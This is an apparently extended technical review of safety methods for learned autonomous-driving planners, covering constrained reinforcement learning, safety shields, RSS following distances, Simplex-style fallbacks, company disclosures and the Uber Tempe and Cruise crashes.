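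Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested whether a policy does better when it is warned of likely violations. They trained an extra network to predict how many steps remain before the next violation, up to 60 steps ahead, and added its output to the policy's inputs. They trained the policy on 5,000 recorded scenes from either Waymo's public dataset or nuPlan and tested it on 1,000 others. Only collisions and leaving the road counted as violations, each with a cost of 2.

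The table shows results without the predictions, then with them. For comparison, replaying the recorded human drives gave an average cost of 0.16 on Waymo scenes and 0.07 on nuPlan scenes. The car was off the road in 2 per cent of the Waymo scenes and 1 per cent of the nuPlan scenes.

| Method | Waymo: average cost | Waymo: scenes off road | nuPlan: average cost | nuPlan: scenes off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
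| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 16% → 21% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 19% → 20% |
| Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 20% → 14% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 9% → 21% |
| Trust region with PID multiplier | 1.15 → 1.22 | 36% → 12% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 48% → 20% |
| OnCRPO (switches between raising reward and cutting cost) | 2.61 → 1.60 | 22% → 21% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 11% → 15% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 12% → 9% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 14% → 8% |

The predictions lowered the cost for four of the five methods on Waymo scenes and for three on nuPlan. Even the best policies left the road in 8 or 9 per cent of scenes. The average cost can also be misleading. Without predictions, the PID method had the lowest average cost on Waymo scenes, but it left the road in more than a third of them, three times as often as P3O.

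Policies with low costs on familiar data often did worse on unfamiliar data. All five methods without predictions had higher costs on Waymo scenes when trained on nuPlan, and OnCRPO's cost nearly tripled, from 2.6 to 7.6. A little noise in the simulated lidar raised CPO's cost from about 2 to more than 10, but the cost stayed below 3 when CPO used the predictions.

Li, Kooij and Spaan tested a budget close to zero in SMARTS, a traffic simulator. Colliding, leaving the road or driving in the wrong direction counted as 10, and the limit on the average per trip was 0.01. Ignoring discounting, this allows two violations in 2,000 trips. The table shows the number of violations in 2,000 test runs of each scenario, and the number of runs in all three scenarios that timed out before the car reached its goal.

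| Method | Overtaking | Junction without lights | T-junction | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID multiplier | 430 | 214 | 289 | 0 |
| SAC with Lagrange multiplier | 196 | 53 | 81 | 2 |
| CAL (deliberately high cost estimates) | 193 | 24 | 36 | 19 |
| ORAC (tail-risk cost estimates) | 100 | 19 | 33 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 103 | 14 | 21 | 5 |

No method came close to two violations. COX-Q committed between 7 and about 50 times that number, and ORAC had a similar safety record in overtaking partly because it failed to finish 887 of the 2,000 runs. Overtaking was hard partly because other cars in the simulator change lane instantly and without signalling. The researchers also trained each policy only once, so small differences between methods mean little. They had chosen the tiny limit to keep the constraint active throughout training, and there was reason for the multiplier to rise.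 The remaining violations therefore reflect how hard the situations were to learn, whereas in the bus example the problem is the budget itself.

Li and colleagues' 2026 risk-sensitive study of junctions without traffic lights comes closest to testing a budget against a fixed penalty. Its reward subtracted 50 points for a collision and added 50 for arriving, which is a mild penalty by the standards of Knox and colleagues. With this reward alone, 21 per cent of runs ended in a violation and 3.5 per cent ended with the car stuck. Adding a Lagrange multiplier reduced violations to 12 per cent but increased stuck runs to 13 per cent, so the success rate hardly changed, at 75 per cent. The multiplier helped more in denser traffic, where violations fell from 35 to 23 per cent and success rose from 61 to 68 per cent.

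A method with a state-wise multiplier did no better than the ordinary Lagrangian in normal traffic. It had violations in 14 per cent of runs and got stuck in 22 per cent. The proposed method, which maximises the average of the worst quarter of outcomes, cut violations to between 4 and 6 per cent in normal traffic and 8 to 9 per cent in dense traffic. But it also corrected unsafe actions at run time, so these figures don't show how much the tail-risk measure contributed.

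Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) reject expected-cost limits in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* because, they argue, such limits can still permit violations, especially early in training or in unfamiliar traffic. Their policy can speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lane, but a safe-distance calculation rules out some of these actions at each step. They report much better safety and efficiency than earlier methods, but they tested the system in a simulator that supplied the exact position of every vehicle.

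### When a budget is worth the extra work

Paternain and colleagues point out that fixed weights and budgets lead to the same set of trade-offs between reward and cost. In principle, a well-set penalty can therefore achieve what a budget does, except when several policies tie. A budget is more practical because a limit such as "no more than two hard brakes per 100 km" is easier to state than a penalty in points, and because the multiplier can adjust as the policy improves.

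However, developers have to estimate violations separately, tune the multiplier's settings and handle a policy that may alternate between meeting and exceeding the budget. The extra work is worthwhile for quantities that vary by degree and come up on most trips, such as hard braking, following distance or small amounts of speeding, because the data give a good estimate of the average and an occasional excess is tolerable.

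*Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. It accepts that a penalty may be the better choice for something the developer merely wants to discourage, but argues that convenience doesn't justify turning a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off. This is a good argument for constraints in general, but it doesn't support a budget averaged over all trips, which already lets fewer violations on some trips offset more on others.

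For the school bus, a fixed penalty of more than 40 points would be enough, because passing saves 40 seconds. It would apply in full from the first encounter, without waiting for a multiplier to rise. If developers can't tell how much the planner might gain from a violation, they can set a violation budget per encounter and adjust the penalty during training to meet it. Either way, the training data must include many school buses, and a run-time check has to catch the remaining violations.

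Developers who use a multiplier should save many versions of the network and test each one on a fixed set of encounters for every rule. Otherwise they may pick a version saved when violations had swung above the budget, or one that meets the overall budget while breaking the same rule every time it applies.

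## Checking each action with a safety shield

Training does not eliminate all violations, so developers may add a shield, which allows an action only if the car can still obey the rule afterwards.

### Building a shield from a rule and a model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields from software verification to reinforcement learning. Their method needs two things before training starts. One is a rule in temporal logic stating that something bad never happens, for example:

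always (light is red AND car is behind the stop line → car stays behind the line)

The other is an abstraction, a coarse finite-state model of how the surroundings can change. It can leave out most of the world, but it must include every possible change that matters to the rule.

Software then treats the problem as a game. At each turn, the surroundings change in some way the model allows, then the car picks an action. The car loses if it ever breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the car can obey the rule indefinitely, whatever the surroundings do. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the car in this region.

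The shield therefore has to act well before a violation. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 28 metres to stop. It is still in the winning region at 35 metres from a red light, but at 25 metres it is outside, even though it has not yet broken any rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once switched, must stay in its new position for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The software derived this limit from the safety rule and its model of the tank.

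Rules about duration, like the one for the valve, are useful in driving too. Suppose a camera detects an extended stop arm in 99 per cent of time steps, at ten steps per second. If errors are independent, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one miss during a thirty-second stop. A rule that considers only the present step would let the car move as soon as the camera missed the arm. A better rule would require the arm to appear folded for two full seconds before the car may move.

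In their driving test, a toy car learned to circle a block in a small simulated world. The software built the shield in two seconds, and the shield's only input was which side of the car was close to a wall. The car with the shield learned faster and never crashed, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training.

### Restricting the choice or correcting it

A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the policy choose freely and changes the action only if it is unsafe. The post-posed kind also works with a trained policy that can't be retrained. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the policy rank several actions so the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

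Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 47 works and divided them by how the shield changes the action. Suppose a policy proposes to accelerate where only braking at 2 m/s² or harder is safe:

- **Masking** removes every unsafe option beforehand, so the policy can't propose to accelerate.
- **Replacement** substitutes some other safe action, such as full braking.
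- **Projection** picks the safe action closest to the proposal, here braking at exactly 2 m/s².

Eighteen of the 47 works are about driving. Of these, seven use replacement, six use masking and five use projection. Only two include physical experiments, one of them with a small racing car.

### Barrier functions and reachable sets

Positions and speeds are continuous, and a finite model that divides them finely soon becomes too large to solve. Many shields therefore use the continuous values directly.

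A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The shield permits only actions that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The car may approach the edge quickly while it is far away, but it must slow its approach as it gets closer and can never cross it.

For a stop line at distance d, h could be d − v²/(2b), the distance left over after braking from speed v at rate b. If α(h) is k·h, the largest permitted acceleration is b·(kh/v − 1). With v at 15 m/s, b at 4 m/s² and k at 0.5 per second, the car may still accelerate slightly at 60 metres from the line. At 40 metres it must brake at 2.4 m/s² or more, and at 28 metres it must brake at the full 4 m/s². Doubling k reduces the required braking at 40 metres to 0.8 m/s². The car still stops in time if the model is exact, but it keeps its speed for longer and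 has less room for error. Krasowski and colleagues note that finding a suitable h is difficult, especially when obstacles move.

A reachable-set check instead calculates every position that the car and each other road user could occupy at a future time t, and requires that:

R_car(t) ∩ R_other(t) = ∅ for every t from 0 to T

That is, the two sets of positions must not overlap at any time up to the horizon T. The plan must also end in a state from which the car can remain safe, such as a standstill in a suitable place. Otherwise a plan could pass the check and still leave the car unable to avoid a collision just after T.

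These sets grow quickly. Suppose a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s can speed up or brake at 2 m/s². After two seconds, the cyclist will be between 6 and 14 metres further along, but after four seconds the range is 6 to 36 metres. A long horizon can therefore rule out a large part of the road, while a short one may not leave the car time to react.

### A safe following distance and its parameters

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of safe distances, grew out of the split planner described earlier. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases it on five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

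The formula for following another car assumes a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as it ever will, while the car behind keeps accelerating for its whole response time and only then brakes. The minimum safe gap is:

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)}

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_min is its minimum braking afterward, and b_max is the front car's maximum braking.

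Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s during the response time, then covers another 32 metres while braking. The front car stops within 14.1 metres, so the safe gap is 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres.

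The result depends heavily on the braking assumptions. The table also shows how many 4.5-metre cars an hour could pass along one lane at 15 m/s with exactly this gap.

| Rear car's minimum braking (m/s²) | Front car's maximum braking (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stops instantly | 39.8 | 1,220 |
| 4 | 8 | 25.7 | 1,790 |
| 4 | 6 | 21.0 | 2,120 |
| 6 | 8 | 15.0 | 2,770 |

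A developer who wants smoother traffic can assume that the car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, which shortens the required gap by more than 10 metres. The formula and its proof stay the same, and the shield will record no violations. But if the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it will hit the stopped car in front at about 9 m/s (33 km/h) in the scenario on which the formula is based. The choice of parameters can therefore favour progress over safety even though the rule has no term for progress.

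Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the front car can stop instantly would be safest but would prevent normal traffic flow. They argue that regulators should set the assumed values, which could differ for robots and people and for dry and icy roads.

In RSS, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest. The model doesn't require the car to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind, because the car might be unable to do that and also brake for a vehicle in front. A courtesy rule such as "do not block others" could create the same conflict if developers added it to the shield as another hard constraint.

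### What the guarantee covers

Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS aims to make collision avoidance a mathematical theorem that follows from obeying its rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that cars driving one behind another under RSS do not collide. The guarantee assumes that other drivers stay within the model's limits, and it does not cover every accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying off the road.

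The guarantee also fails if the model is wrong. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues designed needs to work only where its model holds, so the game counts any event the model rules out as a win for the car, and the shield permits every action afterward. Suppose the model says that a traffic light always shows amber before red, and a faulty light skips amber. The shield would then stop enforcing the rule, unless engineers had added a separate response such as pulling over.

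When no reliable model is available, software can learn one. In most test environments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields built from a learned model allowed about as many violations as shields built from the true model. However, the shield keeps the policy out of states that would provide data for correcting the model, so the learner needs to explore somewhat beyond what the shield allows.

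Missed objects are a more ordinary problem. A shield that receives no pedestrian from perception will approve a path through the pedestrian.

Sometimes no safe action is left, for example when a lorry sheds its load just in front of the car. One common design then continues the last plan that passed the check, and another relaxes the limit. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) relaxed the limits for a drone, allowing violations at a high penalty so that their software could always find an action. About 0.2 per cent of training steps broke a nominally hard limit.

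Finally, the shield enforces only the rules it contains. A car that passes a stopped school bus at walking pace, with two metres to spare and nobody nearby, can satisfy the RSS distances throughout. The rule to stay stopped for the bus is not about collisions, so someone has to encode it separately. It should be easier to encode than most driving rules, because a stopped car can comply by staying where it is.

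Even then, the shield would only prevent the planner from sacrificing the stop for progress. It would not correct a wrong forecast that triggers an exception to the rule, or detect a stop arm that the perception system misses.

### Whether a policy comes to depend on its shield

Suppose one policy proposes to wait behind a school bus, and another proposes to pass it but a shield blocks the pass every time. The two cars behave identically and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the first policy. Alshiekh and colleagues describe one version in which the policy gets the normal reward even when the shield replaces its action, and another in which it gets a penalty for the unsafe proposal. They say the shield has to stay on after training in both versions.

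Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence with a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so following the path closely meant breaking the limit. They trained some policies without a safety filter, a shield that makes the smallest correction needed, and others with the filter and a penalty for each correction. They then tested all the policies with and without the filter. The highest possible score was 250.

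| Training | Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 200 | 222 |
| No filter | 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 |
| Filter | 0.1 on corrections | 213 | 11 |
| Filter | 1 on corrections | 214 | 31 |
| Filter | 10 on corrections | 211 | 211 |
| Filter | 100 on corrections | 202 | 202 |

Policies trained behind the filter with a small penalty could hardly fly without it. Those trained with a penalty of 10 or more scored as well on average without the filter as with it, though the results varied more between runs. Larger penalties reduced the number of violations, but every policy still broke the limits once the filter was off.

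The effect may be weaker for rules that seldom apply. The drone's path left the permitted area on every lap, so its policy had many corrections to learn from. Corrections involving stopped school buses would be as rare in training as violations, so the penalty would have little effect unless developers simulated many such encounters.

A policy's dependence on its shield matters because shields sometimes fail. Suppose a shield misses two stopped buses in 100, and the policy would pass five in 100 without it. If these failures are independent, the car passes one bus in 1,000. If the policy learns to propose passing every bus, the car passes one in 50, 20 times as many. In practice the failures are unlikely to be independent, because the policy and the shield often use the same cameras. Developers can measure the policy's own failure rate by running it in simulation with the shield off.

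Removing the shield from training is not a good solution either. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent without a shield learned to cross a grid with lava and earned a reasonable reward, but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) instead alternates training steps that improve performance with blocks of steps that improve safety. It aims for a policy that needs fewer corrections, because the filter's guarantee does not extend to the policy itself.

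Others treat the policy and the filter as one system. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter need not reduce long-run performance. Such a filter intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest possible safe region. If training finds the best policy with this filter on, and the filter stays on in deployment, the two together perform as well as the best policy that never breaks the limit. The theorem does not cover how the policy behaves without the filter.

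Researchers tested the idea with a simulated wheeled robot. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and approved the action only if the robot could come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in any of five training runs on either of two tasks. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred in training without a filter. The first filter's result depended on a stationary robot being safe, whereas a car stopped on a railway crossing is not.

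### What shields cost in progress

The theorem applies to a perfect filter, and real ones are usually stricter than necessary. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Brain-SAD* that too tight a boundary on the safe region reduces the reward a driving policy can achieve. Their system tightens or loosens the boundary according to the risk from nearby vehicles, and they report more successful drives in less time than with earlier methods. But if the boundary can loosen, an error in the risk estimate can also let an unsafe action through.

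Shields can also reduce progress when the policy doesn't account for them. If the policy keeps choosing actions that would cross the boundary and the shield keeps blocking them, the motion becomes jerky, which engineers call chattering. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulation, training with the filter and a correction penalty cut a measure of jerkiness by up to 75 per cent compared with ordinary training without penalties. On a real drone, the same approach raised the flight score by up to 20 per cent.

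Late intervention also has drawbacks. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that most corrective shields do nothing until the policy is about to take an unsafe action, and may then force a safe but poor one. For example, a car with such a shield might keep its speed as it approaches a queue and then brake hard, where a human driver would have eased off the accelerator earlier.

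A policy can learn to avoid triggering these corrections. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train with the same filter they will use later, so they experience what happens when it overrides them and learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. Krasowski and colleagues compared several ways of training on a simulated quadrotor. A penalty for each intervention gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Replacing unsafe actions led to far fewer interventions than projecting each one onto the nearest safe action. Policies that needed fewer interventions often earned more reward.

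These rates come from a drone holding its position, so they don't predict how often a shield would intervene in traffic. For driving, the survey by Krasowski and colleagues reports comparisons between types of shield. In a 2022 study by Xiao Wang, a car reached its goal less often with masking than with projection, possibly because masking left it only three coarse actions to choose from. A 2021 study by Brosowsky and others found that learning was slightly faster with masking.

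A count of interventions for each rule is more useful to a developer than the total. The shield may enforce a following-distance rule many times an hour with little effect on safety or journey time. But if it has to enforce the school bus rule at every encounter, the policy has not learned to stop, and the car stays behind the bus only because of the shield.

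## Rule-based fallbacks in driving systems

When a shield rejects a path, the car needs another, often within a fraction of a second. A fallback is the simpler planner, manoeuvre or human adviser that then takes over. The standard pattern is the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable planner that nobody can fully verify, a simpler one that engineers trust, and a switch between them.

### The Simplex architecture

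The computer scientist Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts a list correctly, but they can't prove the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast program safely:

1. Let it rearrange the items in the list, but not add, delete or change any.
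2. Start a timer based on the speed its developers promised.
3. When it finishes, check that the list is in order, which takes a single pass.
4. If the check fails or time runs out, sort the list with the slow program.

The result is always correct, no matter how bad the fast program is. At worst, the user waits for the timer and then for the slow program.

Driving has no equivalent of the third step, because no quick check can prove that a steering command is right. Sha instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it might not, the switch rejects the command. Otherwise, the switch accepts it without proof that it is right. He cites the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses control laws from the older 747. The 777's more complex main software should keep the aircraft within the conditions those older laws can handle.

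Like a shield, the switch from a car's main planner to its fallback must act early enough to allow time for the handover. Suppose a car is approaching a stalled lorry at 20 m/s, its fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and handing over control takes 0.3 seconds. The car needs 46 metres to stop, including the distance it travels during the handover, so the switch must act before the gap falls below that, even if the main planner has a way round the lorry. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls this switching logic the key challenge in designing such a system.

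Simplex originally required engineers to prove in advance that the backup controller was safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks at run time can replace that proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. A fallback can therefore be a learned planner, as long as something checks its plans.

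*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the checks in driving mostly concern collisions, road boundaries and whether the car can carry out a manoeuvre. Like the RSS distances, these checks don't cover the duty to stop for a school bus.

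### SafetyNet's learned planner and its rules

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, tested this pattern in San Francisco while working at Woven Planet, a Toyota company. They trained a planner to imitate 300 hours of human driving, then passed each path it proposed through three sets of rules:

- **Feasibility.** Acceleration, curvature and similar quantities must stay within limits the team had measured on a real vehicle.
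- **Legality.** The path must not run a stop sign or red light, violate right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collision.** The path must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users or come too close to them.

If a path fails any check, the fallback generates a set of simple alternatives that follow the lane. Some hold a speed, some hold a distance to the vehicle ahead, and some make an emergency stop. It applies the same checks to each and picks the surviving path τⁱ closest to the rejected path τ̄:

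τ = argmin ‖τ̄ − τⁱ‖₂

Choosing the passing path closest to the rejected one keeps the ride smooth, but it also carries over some of the planner's preference for progress. Suppose the rejected path covers 40 metres in four seconds, and three straight alternatives that pass the checks cover 30, 15 and 5 metres. The fallback picks the 30-metre path, although the others may leave a larger margin.

In simulation, Vitelli and colleagues counted these events per 1,000 miles:

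| Event | Learned planner alone | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Harsh braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the recorded human | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The fallback removed 95 per cent of collisions but made driving slower. It kept collisions low even for planners that were trained on less than 50 hours of data and drove badly without it. A good safety record for such a system is therefore weak evidence of how well the learned planner inside it drives.

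The planner often cut corners too closely, and it sometimes treated a large vehicle as car-sized. The fallback caught most of these errors. In one simulated scene, the last approved path had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The fallback could not restore a comfortable gap. It had no rule about distance from the line, and it did not fully allow for errors in predicting what others would do.

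The system drove just over 150 miles on the road with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time. That distance is too short to confirm the simulated collision rate, because at 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a 150-mile test has about an even chance of having no collisions.

### PDM-Closed and the limits of a simple planner

PDM-Closed, the 2023 planner described at the start, reverses SafetyNet's arrangement: rules propose the paths, and no part of it is learned.

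Dauner and colleagues also built a hybrid in which a network adjusts the path only beyond the first two seconds. The simulator's steering and speed controller never uses that later part, so the hybrid drives exactly as PDM-Closed does. When they let the network adjust the whole path, the score in simulations where other traffic reacts fell from 92 to 58. All the leading entries in that year's nuPlan competition combined learned forecasts with rule-based correction.

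Simple planners also fail. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, and it relies on detailed maps and precise perception. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) reports that PDM-Closed got past a parked car only in the easiest of ten overtaking scenes, which had no oncoming traffic. With jaywalkers, it did worse than the basic car-following formula it builds on, because it evaluates possible speeds over only the next two seconds. In one scene, it avoided pedestrians by swerving around them at high speed.

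PDM-Closed makes an emergency stop only if it expects a collision within two seconds, which is too late at higher speeds. A car travelling at speed v covers 2v in two seconds and needs v²/(2b) to stop at deceleration b, so it can avoid hitting a stationary object only if v is at most 4b. That limit is 16 m/s (58 km/h) if b is 4 m/s², and 12 m/s (43 km/h) on a wet road where b is 3 m/s².

### What companies disclose about their checks

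Waymo comes closest to SafetyNet's arrangement, with a separate onboard layer that checks proposed paths. In 2026, Waymo called this layer independent and said it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. In 2025, however, Waymo said that one foundation model predicts other road users' behaviour, generates the car's paths and produces "signals for trajectory validation". The same model outputs the list of objects that makes the validation possible. If it misses a stop arm, the planner and the checker may both miss it, unless the checker has another source of information. In these accounts, Waymo does not specify such a source or say what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

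In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, warned that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best AI models still hallucinate. A validation layer that uses AI also carries this risk, although the two systems are less likely to make the same mistake if developers train them separately.

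NVIDIA's software for Mercedes-Benz is closer to Simplex. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described it in a speech transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). A learned model called Alpamayo runs alongside a traceable "classical" system, and a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them. Alpamayo drives when the evaluator is confident that it can do so safely, and the classical system drives otherwise.

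Sha's switch depends on whether the simple controller could still recover, while Huang's depends on confidence. A learned planner can be confidently wrong, especially about a rare rule that its training hardly covered. Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures confidence, how quickly it switches, or whether the classical system has to confirm that it can take over.

In other material, NVIDIA describes the classical system as a safety-certified perception and planning stack, so the system seems to have its own perception as well as its own planner. For robotaxis, NVIDIA describes guardrails made of deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, but doesn't disclose the rules. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" but doesn't explain how they work. Huang's claim that Mercedes-Benz's CLA is the world's safest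 car refers to a Euro NCAP rating. That rating covers crash protection and active safety features and doesn't establish how well the evaluator switches.

In the CLA, a human driver remains the final fallback. EVMagz reports that the version sold in China uses software from the Chinese company Momenta, so NVIDIA's description does not apply to that version. A planned robotaxi based on the S-Class would have no driver to rely on. Soares confirms in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that the robotaxi will have both the end-to-end and the classical system. Mercedes-Benz also names NVIDIA's driverless software and Alpamayo, and calls the result "safety-first autonomy", a phrase that does not explain the design.

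In 2024, the driver-assistance company Mobileye described a design that combines a primary system, a fallback, and a guardian that checks the primary's output. The car uses the primary's output if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's output otherwise. A wrong output therefore requires at least two of the three to fail. If each fails once in 1,000 cases, independently of the others, the car gets a wrong output about three times in a million. But if low sun causes all three to fail once in 10,000 cases, it adds 100 failures per million, far more than the three from independent failures.

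Tesla has disclosed much less. In October 2025 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described a single network that turns camera images into driving commands and explained why Tesla prefers it to separate modules. He did not describe an independent checker or a parallel planner. The cars may still have one, but outsiders can't assess it without more disclosure.

The Chinese supplier Huawei announced in 2024 that an "instinctive safety network" backs up its end-to-end driving model. The name suggests a second learned network, but it doesn't indicate what triggers the network or whether it includes any written rules.

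### Stopping, pulling over or asking for help

When no planner on board has an acceptable way to continue, the car needs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable stop where a crash is less likely. It may stop in its lane, pull over, or drive a short distance to a safer place.

Pulling over usually clears the road, but the car has to detect what is around it to move safely. Stopping in the lane requires less sensing but exposes the car to traffic from behind. The best choice depends on what has gone wrong. The entries below are illustrations, not any company's rules.

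| Situation | First response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensors fail | Brake steadily in the lane | The car can't check a path to the kerb |
| A computer overheats but still works | Pull over | The car can still see, and may soon lose the ability to move |
| Road layout is unclear | Wait and ask a remote adviser | Waiting is safe, and a person may understand the scene |
| The car has hit something it can't identify | Stay still | A person may be under or beside it |
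| The car is on a railway crossing | Move off if the path is clear | Staying is more dangerous than moving |

Remote advice is too slow to prevent an imminent collision. At 15 m/s, a car travels 150 metres while a person spends ten seconds looking at the video and answering. Waymo's remote staff therefore answer questions and suggest routes while the car keeps control of the driving. Remote advice suits a car that has already stopped, but it makes the adviser's judgement part of the safety system. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote adviser gave it a mistaken answer.

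### Delayed braking in Tempe

The first pedestrian death involving an automated test car shows how several fallbacks can fail together. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle. The car was travelling at 71 km/h.
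- **5.2 to 2.6 seconds:** The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and then to "bicycle". At each change, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.
- **1.5 seconds:** The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her.
- **1.2 seconds:** She was fully in the lane, and the car could no longer steer round her. The software recognised an emergency, which triggered a one-second delay before any hard braking.
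- **0.2 seconds:** The delay ended. The car sounded an alarm and began to slow down.

The car hit her at 63 km/h. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. It gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the human operator time to take over. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software only warned the operator and slowed gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to reduce the impact.

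By a simple calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 28 km/h if the brakes had delivered 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency, without that second's delay. Real brakes take time to build up force, so the speed would have been somewhat higher.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The last fallback was the operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

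Uber's one-second delay before braking addressed a real problem with false alarms. A monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm per 1,000 checks would cause 36 hard stops an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would be less dangerous than waiting a full second, because it would delay braking by only 0.2 seconds. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce false stops to about one every 28,000 hours. The benefit would be smaller in practice because false alarms often last longer than one check. A drifting plastic bag, for example, can trigger several in a row.

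The software did not recognise the constraint at first because it had no provision for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing point. Once it recognised the danger, it prioritised avoiding unnecessary braking over the constraint for a second. Engineers had deliberately built in this priority, more for comfort and to avoid the risks of sudden braking than for progress, so the crash is not an example of a trained policy violating its rules.

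### A pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report included a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. Exponent found that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop, but the software failed to keep track of her. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without investigating.

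The car moved because its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, according to the defect report Cruise filed with NHTSA in November 2023, which covered 950 vehicles. The software was programmed to respond by pulling out of traffic, but the car should have stayed still. Cruise changed the software to keep the car stationary after a similar crash.

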